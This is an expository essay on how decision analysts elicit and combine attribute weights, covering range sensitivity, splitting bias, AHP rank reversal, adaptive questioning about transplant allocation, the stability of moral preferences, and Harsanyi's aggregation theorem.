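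To rank the attributes by importance, Stewart and colleagues multiplied each attribute's rate by its widest gap in the data. For distance, this gap was 4,415 nautical miles, which made 30.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the medical score. Proximity therefore accounts for 81% of the combined spread. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports this figure alongside the 9% that the lung committee gave placement efficiency and the 10% from a public exercise. According to a footnote, the 81% comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which might be too far for a transplant, and proximity's share is "far less" at more ordinary distances. The same formula gives the following shares for other maximum distances.

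| Longest distance considered (nautical miles) | Share of proximity | Share of medical score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 19% | 42% |
| 500 | 32% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 27% |
| 4,415 | 81% | 10% |

Every row describes the same policy. Someone who wanted to show that the old rules cared too much about geography could quote the last row, and someone defending them could quote the first. The rate of exchange is the same in all four: 25 points on the medical score offset about 143 nautical miles. (Even that is an average, because the old rules had hard boundaries between distance zones and ignored distance within each zone.)

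The lung committee also learned from exchange rates what its own answers meant. According to the minutes from OPTN (2020), one day less of expected survival on the waiting list was worth 1.2 nautical miles under the old policy and 47 under the weights from the committee's AHP answers. The second figure is so high mostly because the distance scale is long. Urgency had 27% of the weight over 365 days, while efficiency had 9% and a distance scale of about 5,000 nautical miles. If both scales are straight lines, those numbers alone make a day worth about 41 miles. One member found the rates unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included some numbers. The committee was due to repeat the exercise two days later.

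### Whether people adjust to the range

Analysts could avoid the problem by stating the range, provided that people take it into account. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this with students who used SMART to weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a gas plant. The instructions explained, with an example, that weights should reflect ranges. The students then gave new weights for the same tasks with a different range on one attribute, such as 0 to 15 break-ins a year in the neighbourhood instead of 0 to 20. Twenty students gave 40 revised weights, of which one was correct and 19 moved in the right direction, no better than chance.

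The required changes were small, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, so random variation could have hidden a real adjustment. The second experiment required a larger change. It described three cars by fuel economy and weight in pounds, with economy counting twice as much. In the scenario, an invention then doubled every car's miles per gallon, so economy should have counted four times as much. But 24 of 34 students said the importance weights should stay the same, and only five gave the right answer. Another 35 students were told that the importance weights had to change, and two thirds of those who gave usable answers changed them in the wrong direction.

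Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) varied attribute ranges and compared direct ratio judgements with weights inferred statistically from people's overall evaluations. People adjusted their weights too little under both methods, and less under the direct one. Von Nitzsch and Weber devised an index of this adjustment that is 0 for none and 1 for the full amount. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on direct ratings, swing weights and trade-offs. Direct ratings hardly responded to the range, and the other two methods responded significantly but too little. Monat puts the index at 0.12 for direct ratings,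 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

Whether this changes the choice depends on how close the options are. With the longer waiting scale, raising the weight on waiting from 0.60 to about 0.65 is enough to put B back in first place, although the full correction is 0.79. Applicants who adjust as little as Fischer's direct raters would stay with A, while those who adjust as much as the swing weighters would return to B. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found that the students' faulty weights changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases.

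Monat constructs a case in which even swing weighting picks the wrong option. A buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on mileage, performance and style is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is the best on everything except price, and almost anyone would pay the extra $200 for it. But if the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100, the cheapest car gets the top score for price and beats the most expensive one by 7.0 to 3.0. If the buyer corrects the weights by the 0.62 typical of swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

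When people call something important, they may have a plausible range in mind, such as the rents they normally see, and so have no reason to change their opinion when an analyst drops one apartment from the list. If so, their weights are fine and the analyst's scale is wrong. Monat therefore recommends "global" scales that run from the worst to the best level the person would consider, say $4,000 to $6,000 for a television, regardless of which options are available. Such a scale would help the car buyer, but its ends are hard to pin down, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than those based on stated ones. The 4,415-mile distance scale in the lung case is about as global as a scale can be, yet importance ratings fit it only if the people giving them were thinking of a candidate 4,415 miles away.

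### Splitting attributes and switching methods

The list of attributes also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the same three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more total weight when it was split into more attributes. The effect, known as *splitting bias*, occurred with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker when the weights came from judgements of whole options.

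Jacobi and Hobbs propose in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* that people start by giving every item the same weight, then move towards what they actually think but stop too early. Suppose an applicant whose real weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 goes only halfway. With three attributes on the list, urgency gets 0.32 and waiting 0.47, and household B wins comfortably. If the office replaces urgency with three items, for instance overcrowding, damp and risk of eviction, the list has five items and urgency starts at three fifths. Its total weight rises to 0.45, and the weight of waiting falls to 0.40. If A scores 1.0 and B 0.2 on each of the new items, A now wins by 0.56 to 0.54. An official who wanted A to get the flat could therefore change the result by splitting urgency into more items.

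Researchers at first disagreed about whether individuals have this bias. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) objected that the earlier studies had averaged weights over large groups. Averages drift towards equal weights anyway, so they can show a pattern that no individual followed. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) summarises a new experiment in which Pöyhönen and two colleagues looked at individual answers and found that the weights did change with the structure of the list. Rankings are especially vulnerable to this bias. If the caseworkers rank two halves of urgency first and second out of four, the averaging formula gives urgency 0.79 in total, compared with 0.61 when it was one item. The public exercise on lungs listed blood type, sensitisation and height as one item, "candidate biology". These experiments suggest that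 the three would have received more weight in total if the network had listed them separately.

Different methods can also give the same person different weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recruited 407 people over the internet, most of them students, to compare five methods. Each participant thought of three jobs they might really take, chose two to five attributes, and weighted them by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-offs and one version of AHP, in random order. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the participants and produced the same complete ranking for 56%. Participants were about equally satisfied with the results of each method, so their opinions could not settle which one was right.

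Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen trace the disagreement between methods to the numbers people choose from. AHP allows whole numbers up to nine, and with SMART many people use multiples of ten because they start by giving the least important attribute 10. Someone who ranks waiting above urgency and urgency above fit may write 30, 20 and 10 under SMART, which gives waiting a weight of 0.50. Under swing weighting, which starts from 100, the same person may write 100, 90 and 80, which gives waiting a weight of 0.37. Pöyhönen concludes that many answers contain little more than a ranking, although the theory treats them as ratios.

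This evidence comes mainly from students with nothing at stake, and Pöyhönen noted in 1998 that nobody had reported whether the biases occur in real applications. The lung committee's second thoughts about distance suggest that at least one of them does. Those second thoughts also fit Pöyhönen's advice to combine methods and let people see and revise the results as they go. In one experiment in the thesis, people who knew more about the methodology showed less bias.

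### The dispute over AHP

AHP has been more controversial than the other methods, partly because analysts often use it to score the options as well as to weight the attributes. In its original form, the scores on each attribute add up to 1 across the options, so each option's score depends on which other options are included. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding a copy of an existing option could reverse the ranking of the original options.

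This can also happen in the housing example. With weights of 0.45 for urgency, 0.45 for waiting and 0.10 for fit, an ordinary weighted sum ranks B first with 0.57, then A with 0.56 and C with 0.50. Then a new household, D, applies with circumstances identical to B's.

| Household | Weighted sum, with or without D | AHP without D | AHP with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.338 | **0.286** |
| B | **0.57** | **0.348** | 0.237 |
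| C | 0.50 | 0.315 | 0.240 |
| D (same as B) | 0.57 | – | 0.237 |

B falls from first to joint last because another family, D, is in the same position. AHP divides each household's score on a criterion by the total of all households' scores on it. Without D, the totals for waiting and urgency are both 1.7. D has waited as long as B, so including D raises the waiting total to 2.7 but the urgency total only to 1.9. Each year of waiting therefore counts for much less than before, even though the weight on waiting is still 0.45.

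Belton and Gear suggested dividing each score on an attribute by the highest score on that attribute instead of by the total. Adding a copy of an existing option then no longer changes the ranking of the others, but adding an option with a new highest score still can. In 1990 the decision theorist James Dyer argued that rank reversal was a symptom of a deeper fault, which is that AHP's rankings are arbitrary unless the weights are tied to the scales of the scores, as they are in utility theory.

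Saaty, writing partly with Luis Vargas, replied that reversals can be legitimate. People sometimes value an option less when a second one like it turns up, because it is no longer rare, and a method that forbids this would misdescribe their preferences. Saaty later offered two versions of AHP, a "distributive" mode for cases where scarcity matters and an "ideal" mode, which compares each option with the best, for cases where it does not. The scarcity argument is reasonable for someone buying a painting but poor for the flat, since B's twenty years on the list should count for no less when D has waited twenty years too. The analyst must also choose between the two modes, and that choice can decide the outcome.

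The reversal has the same cause as the applicants' switch from B to A when the waiting scale grew. In both cases, the scale behind a weight changed but the weight did not. If the weight on waiting rises from 0.45 to 0.53 when D joins the list, and the other two weights fall to 0.37 and 0.10, B and D tie for first place. But people asked how much more important waiting is than urgency have no reason to make that change, because the question mentions neither a range nor a set of households. Analysts can fix this by including the attribute ranges in the question. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, who treat AHP as another way to estimate the weights in a weighted sum, did so in the AHP questions they gave some participants.

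This kind of rank reversal cannot affect the lung score, because the network used AHP only to compare attributes, and each candidate's ratings come from fixed scales that do not depend on who else is waiting. The missing ranges did affect the score, as the committee member's reaction to the mileage figures showed. The same member suggested something closer to a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between detailed cases and the analyst works out the weights from their choices. Staff at UNOS, the contractor running the network, had considered that method but rejected it because they thought it works less well with patients.

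## Inferring weights from people's choices

People can choose between detailed cases, as the lung committee member suggested, without having to say how important each attribute is. Every option has definite attribute levels, so they don't have to guess what range the analyst means. But the analyst learns very little from a single answer and has to assume a formula to infer weights from the answers.

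### What a choice rules out

Suppose an applicant says that household B should get the flat rather than household A. If the applicant's preferences follow a weighted sum, B must have the higher total:

0.2u + 1.0w + 0.3f > 1.0u + 0.2w + 0.2f

Here u, w and f are the applicant's weights on urgency, waiting time and fit. The inequality simplifies to 0.8w + 0.1f > 0.8u. The possible weights, which add up to 1, form a triangle, and at each corner one attribute has all the weight. The applicant's answer corresponds to a straight line across the triangle and rules out everything on one side of it, which is 44% of the area. With more attributes the line becomes a plane, and each answer divides the set of possible weights into two parts.

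If the applicant also prefers B to C, then 0.5w > 0.3u + 0.2f, and 41% of the original triangle is left. The applicants' weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 lie in that part, but the weight on waiting could still be anything from 0.29 to 1. The trade-off method narrowed the weights more with one question, because the applicant named the exact wait, 10 years, that balanced the most urgent need. A choice shows only whether 10 years is too long or too short. Most people find choosing easier than naming an exact wait, but the analyst needs many more answers.

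### Answers that contain mistakes

A cut is only as good as the answer behind it, and people sometimes misread a question or waver on a close call. The usual remedy is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option i a positive score pᵢ and treats the answers as probabilities:

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* illustrates this with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers for each pair. If 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c and 58 choose b over c, the best-fitting scores are 1, 0.57 and 0.40. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59. The fit is not exact because only two scores can vary to match three percentages.

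The scores measure how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much better they think it is. If two households differ only in that one applied a day earlier, and 99 out of 100 people choose the earlier applicant, that household's score is 99 times the other's, although hardly anyone thinks a day matters much. If half the respondents feel strongly that A should get the flat and half feel just as strongly that B should, the two scores are equal. In the kidney study, the most popular type of patient had a score of 1 and the next 0.24, and Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first more than four times as important.

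To get attribute weights from one person's answers, the analyst replaces the scores with utilities:

P(B chosen over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (U(B) − U(A))))

This *logistic* form is the same model with p = e^(sU), where s describes how consistent the person is. For an applicant with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, B's utility is 0.25 higher than A's. The applicant chooses B 73% of the time if s is 4, and 99% if s is 20. Statistical software estimates s and the weights together, as one coefficient per attribute. If the formula fits, the ratios between a person's coefficients can serve as attribute weights. The overall size of the coefficients reflects consistency, so someone with large coefficients does not necessarily care more than someone with small ones.

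### Choosing the next question

Many possible questions are uninformative. For example, if one household is better than another on every attribute, the answer is obvious and doesn't rule out any possible weights. *Adaptive* methods use the answers so far to pick a question that will be informative whichever way the person responds.

How to choose the next question depends on whether the analyst wants to make a decision or learn the weights themselves. To make a decision, the analyst can use *minimax regret*. The maximum regret of giving the flat to a household is the most by which its total could fall short of the best household's, across all weights that the answers still allow. The analyst provisionally chooses the household with the lowest maximum regret, then asks questions to reduce that regret further.

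| Answers so far | Maximum regret of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.50** |
| B over A | 0.80 | **0.21** | 0.50 |
| B over A, B over C | 0.80 | **0** | 0.50 |

Before any questions, C is the cautious choice. After two answers, B is certain to be the applicant's favourite of the three households, although the weights are still largely unknown. But a new household with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 would beat B if urgency has more than half the weight of waiting, and the two answers don't determine whether it does.

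Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would stay usable as patients and donors change, so they tried to estimate the weights themselves. They also prove a minimum number of questions for doing this. If people can choose either option or say that it is too close to call, Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different sets of answers. Each set of weights that the method must distinguish needs a different set of answers. With d attributes and a permitted error of ε, the number of these sets of weights grows like (1/ε)^(d−1), so the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε). For six attributes and an error of 0.05, there are about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sets of weights to distinguish, so the minimum is 14 questions, ignoring a constant factor.

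This count applies to weighted sums. Learning arbitrary utilities can take exponentially many questions because there can be exponentially many outcomes that each do equally well on a different half of the objectives and score zero on the rest. None of these outcomes is at least as good as another on every objective, so a person's opinion of one can't be used to infer their opinion of the others. With 20 objectives there are 184,756 such outcomes, and no analyst could ask about them all. With six there are only 20, so this argument is a much weaker reason for using weighted sums.

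Zilberstein and colleagues built an algorithm with two phases. The first uses a *cutting-plane* method, which tracks the region of weights that fit the answers so far and finds a point near its middle. It then constructs two outcomes that a person with exactly those weights would find equally good. Choosing either outcome removes a large piece of the region, and the algorithm picks the pair so that the cut falls across the direction in which the weights are least certain. This works fast at first, but it can stall before the weights are accurate enough, and nobody can predict how many questions it will take.

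After at most 30 such questions, the algorithm switches to *sieving*. It now considers only outcomes whose squared scores add up to 1. A person's favourite among these has scores in exact proportion to their weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights. The algorithm starts with a grid of millions of candidates and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the candidates and have the person rank it through a series of choices between two.
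2. Work out which of the other candidates cannot beat the top of that ranking, given everything the person has said.
3. Discard them, which on average removes at least half of the grid.

The cuts from the first phase rule out further candidates without extra questions. The expected number of questions now has an upper limit, which grows roughly with the square of the number of attributes.

In tests on simulated users with six random weights, sieving alone needed more than 100 questions to produce accurate results, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The two-phase algorithm, which combines them, needed fewer than either. Randomly chosen questions had not produced accurate results after 250. A method published by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik in 2024 was about as quick as the two-phase algorithm, but its results were less accurate when the simulated users made mistakes. In that case,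 the two-phase algorithm had 30% less error.

### A survey about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues then used the algorithm to ask people what the US system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Each question showed two options, A and B, with yearly results on six outcomes. In one example, B had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list than A and gained 0.7 more years of life per donor heart. But under B, 95 fewer patients got a transplant within a year, and the transplant rate for patients from poor communities was 5.5 percentage points lower. Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call".

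The table shows the average weights of the 26 people who finished, with the scale that each weight refers to.

| Outcome | Scale, worst to best | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of those not transplanted | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplanted within a year of listing | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
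| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

By these averages, one more year of life per heart is worth about four percentage points of survival on the waiting list. The standard deviations are large, and for hard-to-match patients they exceed the mean, so a few respondents must have given those patients far more weight than the rest did. Zilberstein and colleagues nevertheless averaged the weights and used the result to train a simulated allocation policy.

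The 26 respondents needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. They came from academic communities, 14 had a doctorate and 15 lived in the Northeast of the US, so their weights are a poor guide to what patients or the public want. Another 22 people gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and Zilberstein and colleagues excluded them. Some may have been bored, but if people who disliked the trade-offs or could not decide were more likely to leave, a weighted sum would fit the choices of those who stayed better than the choices of everyone who started.

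The survey ended with ten more questions, chosen at random, to test the weights. Each person's weighted sum predicted 75.8% of their answers exactly, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". Guessing between two options would get about half right. The figure rises to 91.2% if a wrong prediction counts as correct whenever the two options' totals differ by no more than 0.1. This allowance is generous. In the example above, a person with the average weights should prefer option B by about 0.08, nearly all of it because of the 692 deaths, yet the test would count the prediction as correct even if this person chose A.

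Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models, as more flexible predictors, would do better than the weighted sums. Half of the respondents had explained some of their choices in writing, and three language models were given these explanations along with the earlier answers. For this half, the weighted sums got 82.3% of the test questions right. The language models got 64.6 to 73.1% right without the person's fitted weights, and at most 79.2% with them.

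With 13 people answering ten questions each, the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers. Two of the three models were also small. The result gives no sign that the explanations contained anything a weighted sum had missed, but it is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear. Fitting a formula with interactions, such as the multiplicative one, to the same answers would be a more direct test.

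### Whether people have stable weights

A prediction can also fail because the person would answer differently on another day. The best evidence for this comes from hypothetical choices about who should get a donor kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between two patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs.

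In the larger of two experiments, 52 participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five participants never changed an answer. Answers changed most when a person's own fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, so such changes are compatible with stable weights. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since on one controversial pair people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

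Boerstler and colleagues then looked for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Weighted-sum models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs, only five percentage points more than models of two different people (77.7%), which were fitted to all of each person's sessions. Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting a model to just 60 answers. When Boerstler and colleagues ran the same analysis on simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, the sessions agreed on 89.3% of pairs. Agreement was almost seven points lower for the real participants, which suggests that what they cared about did shift somewhat.

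*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger experiment. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, with each patient described by eight features. On average, people changed between 6 and 20% of their answers, depending on the pair. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

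Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on each person's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models than for people who were stable in both. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can predict answers that vary at random. But for the unstable group, predictions also got worse as the number of questions between training and test increased, in three of the four training sessions. This looks like drift, because random variation alone would make predictions equally bad at any distance.

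How a designer should handle drift depends on its cause. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. As Keswani and colleagues point out, the choices look the same either way, so an analyst would have to ask for reasons. In the earlier interviews about kidneys, where people did give reasons, the researchers saw four of the 20 participants change an opinion during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their decisions. When people are still forming a view, answering the questions partly creates the weights that the questions are supposed to measure.

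This is a problem for adaptive methods because each question depends on the earlier answers. If an applicant says "B" by mistake on the first question about the flat, a strict cutting-plane method discards the 44% of the triangle that contains the applicant's real weights, and later answers cannot restore it. Zilberstein and colleagues reduce this problem by also keeping weights that contradict an answer by a small margin.

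In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated people to find out when adaptive questions stop being worthwhile. They compared two adaptive methods with random questions, asking each simulated person up to 50 questions.

| What the simulated person does | Adaptive compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Wavers on close calls | The better adaptive method stays ahead, even with a lot of noise |
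| Has slightly different weights at every question | Little or no advantage |
| Switches to entirely new weights, 5 features | The better method recovers within about 20 questions |
| Switches to entirely new weights, 10 features | No better, sometimes worse |
| Follows if–then rules | About the same when there are few features, slightly better with many |

Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers change mostly on close calls, which adaptive methods can handle. Answers also differ between sessions, which is more of a problem and a reason to repeat a few questions on another day before relying on anyone's weights.

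### People who decline to choose

Most of these experiments made people pick one of the two patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let 62 people flip a coin instead, while another 60 had to pick a patient. Both groups answered the same 15 questions about kidneys. Those who could flip a coin did so 30% of the time.

Some people who would rather flip a coin than choose between two patients must still lean towards one of them. When people had to choose, the less popular patient got 17% of the votes. When another group could also flip a coin, that patient got 23% with each flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 11% with flips left out. If people flipped a coin only when they thought the patients equally deserving, and picked at random when forced to choose, the forced group's figure should also have been about 23%.

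McElfresh and colleagues list other reasons for not choosing, drawn from psychology and philosophy. Both options may be too bad to endorse or too good to turn down. Each may be better in some respect, so neither is clearly better overall. People may also not want to "play god" and may prefer to leave the decision to someone or something else.

These reasons affect what can be inferred about the weights. If an applicant says that A and B are equally deserving, the true weights lie on the line where their totals match, which narrows them down considerably. If the applicant refuses because both families are desperate, the refusal gives no information about the weights, and treating it as a tie would produce a wrong estimate. The heart survey treated "too close to call" as a near-tie, which made little difference to its test because respondents gave that answer only 12 times in 260.

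An office that used language models to predict the answers of people it had not asked would probably lose this information. The 2024 and 2025 models tested in *Who Gets the Kidney?* rarely chose to flip a coin. When they had to choose, 0.2 to 6% of their answers went against their own majority, while 17% of human answers went against the human majority.

### Rules that no set of weights can reproduce

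Some people answer consistently but by a rule that is not a weighted sum. Suppose a caseworker gives priority to any household with an urgency of 0.8 or more, and otherwise to whoever has waited longest. The analyst asks about two pairs of households that fit the flat equally well:

- The caseworker chooses a household with an urgency of 0.8 that has just applied over one with 0.7 that has waited 20 years. In a weighted sum, urgency must then have more than ten times the weight of waiting.
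- The caseworker chooses a household with no urgent need that has waited two years over one with an urgency of 0.7 that has just applied. Waiting must then have more than seven times the weight of urgency.

No weights satisfy both conditions. A strict cutting-plane method would rule out every set of weights, and a Bradley–Terry model would fit weights in between and attribute the conflict to the caseworker's mistakes. If the analyst knows about the threshold, they can use a value function that jumps from 0 to 1 at an urgency of 0.8, and any weights that put urgency above waiting will then fit the choices. But the analyst has to learn about the threshold first, and rules of this kind were common in the kidney interviews.

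Participants in those interviews also simplified their decisions in different ways. Some looked only at the few features they cared about, while others gave each patient a point for every feature in that patient's favour. A value function cannot capture every such rule. For example, if someone counts a patient's children only when the patient is young, the formula needs an interaction between the two features.

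Defenders of weighted sums can reply that the formula only has to predict people's decisions, not describe how they reach them. Sometimes it predicts them perfectly. Suppose a caseworker ranks households by urgency, breaks ties by waiting time, and breaks any remaining ties by fit. If each attribute is either high or low, weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 give the same decision in every case, because a difference on one attribute always outweighs the differences on all later attributes combined. No choice between two households could therefore reveal that the caseworker never adds anything up.

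But the match depends on the kind of cases people saw. If the office later grades urgency from 0 to 1, this caseworker would still put a household with an urgency of 0.5 ahead of one with 0.4 that has waited 20 years longer. The weighted sum would do the opposite, since 4/7 × 0.1 is far less than 2/7. Inferred weights are therefore safest when the system uses them on cases like those in the questions. The heart survey goes beyond such cases on purpose, using invented outcomes to judge policies that may not exist yet.

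Accurate predictions are also not enough if the weights have to justify a decision. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow people's reasoning as well as their verdicts, because people expect a machine making moral decisions to give its reasons, and 17 of their 20 participants wanted AI used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. A housing office might tell a family that it lost the flat because the caseworkers count urgency twice as much as waiting. If the caseworkers actually decide step by step instead of weighing the two factors, that explanation would be false even if the weights predicted their decision correctly.

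## Combining the weights of people who disagree

Even if the housing office knew exactly what each group wants, it would still have to choose one household for the flat using three different sets of weights. The obvious solution is to average the weights, which gives 0.40 for urgency, 0.33 for waiting and 0.27 for fit. Household A then comes first with 0.52, ahead of C with 0.50 and B with 0.49. Adding up the three groups' utilities gives the same ranking, with 1.56 for A, 1.50 for C and 1.48 for B, because each total is three times the household's score under the average weights.

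Adding needs a justification, though. If the office looked after the least satisfied group instead, or held a vote, C would get the flat.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among risky prospects follow expected utility theory.
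2. So do the preferences of whoever decides for the group.
3. If everyone considers two prospects equally good, the decision-maker does too. This is a *Pareto condition*. A stronger version adds that a prospect is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

The decision-maker's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. Danan et al., in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, point out that the version based on Pareto indifference allows negative weights, so one person's gain could lower the decision-maker's utility. Pareto conditions on preference rule out negative weights.

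*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that uses almost no mathematics. Suppose an applicant and a landlord each have utilities from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Let W(a, b) be the office's utility when the applicant has utility a and the landlord has utility b, with W(0, 0) = 0.

The office compares two coin tosses. In a joint toss, heads gives them a and b, and tails gives both of them 0. In a split toss, heads gives the applicant a and the landlord 0, and tails gives the applicant 0 and the landlord b. Each person has the same chances in both tosses and so is indifferent between them. By the Pareto condition, the office must be indifferent too:

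½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). The applicant also considers a utility of a, for certain, exactly as good as a chance of a at the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The landlord has 0 either way, so the office must agree with the applicant, and W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to the landlord, which gives

W(a, b) = g₁a + g₂b

with g₁ = W(1, 0) and g₂ = W(0, 1). These are group weights, and the premises do not fix them. They depend on how good the office thinks it is for the applicant to have the best outcome and the landlord the worst. In the housing example, if one group gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, the flat goes to the favoured group's first choice, whichever group that is. An office could satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises and give the flat to A, B or C.

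The premises are also open to dispute. The proof uses the same pair of coin tosses as the test of additive independence, with people in place of the school and the bus. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the joint toss when a and b are equal, because neither person can end up worse off than the other. This preference violates the Pareto condition. Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If two families have equally good claims to a flat, many people would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them, because the toss gives both a chance. Expected utility theory can't rank a coin toss above both of its possible results.

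Agreement can also rest on contradictory forecasts. Suppose the caseworkers want the office to offer the flat to A because they expect A to accept, while the applicants want the same offer because they expect A to refuse, which would pass the flat to B. One of the groups is wrong about what will happen. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont for the point that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts.

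### Sen's objection

Harsanyi thought he had provided a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but wrote that it yields "only linearity". Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are numbers that predict choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to think they measure how well off people are.

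Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the total is 3.16. By the theorem, the equal split is then better, although total well-being is the same in both cases. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, this would support prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

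Weymark (1991) developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The axioms of expected utility concern only the order in which someone ranks prospects. The cubes of the expected utilities, for example, would represent the same order, but the decision-maker's function would then no longer be a sum.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would still be using these utilities to represent people's interests in every decision while refusing to call them welfare, which Harsanyi called a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale, just as a box that is "twice the size" of another could have twice the volume or twice the side length. On her view, Harsanyi offered a way to make the word precise, and he could not have got its exact meaning wrong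 because it did not yet have one.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead start with the measure of welfare independent of risk that Sen said was missing. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare on this measure, and assume that this person could extend the ranking to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's premises. They prove that the welfare numbers must then also be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Anyone who accepts the premises would therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though not necessarily with equal weights. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the ranking can be extended. If utilities were square roots of welfare, no such extension would exist, and Sen could reply that this is exactly the case that worries him.

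The dispute matters in practice when the utilities did not come from choices between gambles. The three groups' weights on the flat describe trade-offs between guaranteed outcomes, and respondents in the heart transplant survey also compared guaranteed outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding such utilities only if they also predict what the same people would choose under risk.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

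Doubling the landlord's utilities gives numbers that describe the landlord's preferences just as well. But the totals become 1.92 for A, 1.90 for B and 2.00 for C, so C gets the flat instead of A. Adding people's utilities therefore requires a judgement about how large one person's unit is compared with another's.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparisons of *differences* from comparisons of *levels*. Asking which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket compares differences, while asking which friend is worst off compares levels. Summing utilities requires only comparisons of differences, since adding 10 to all of the landlord's utilities raises every household's total by 10 without changing their ranking, but a rule that helps the worst-off person requires comparisons of levels.

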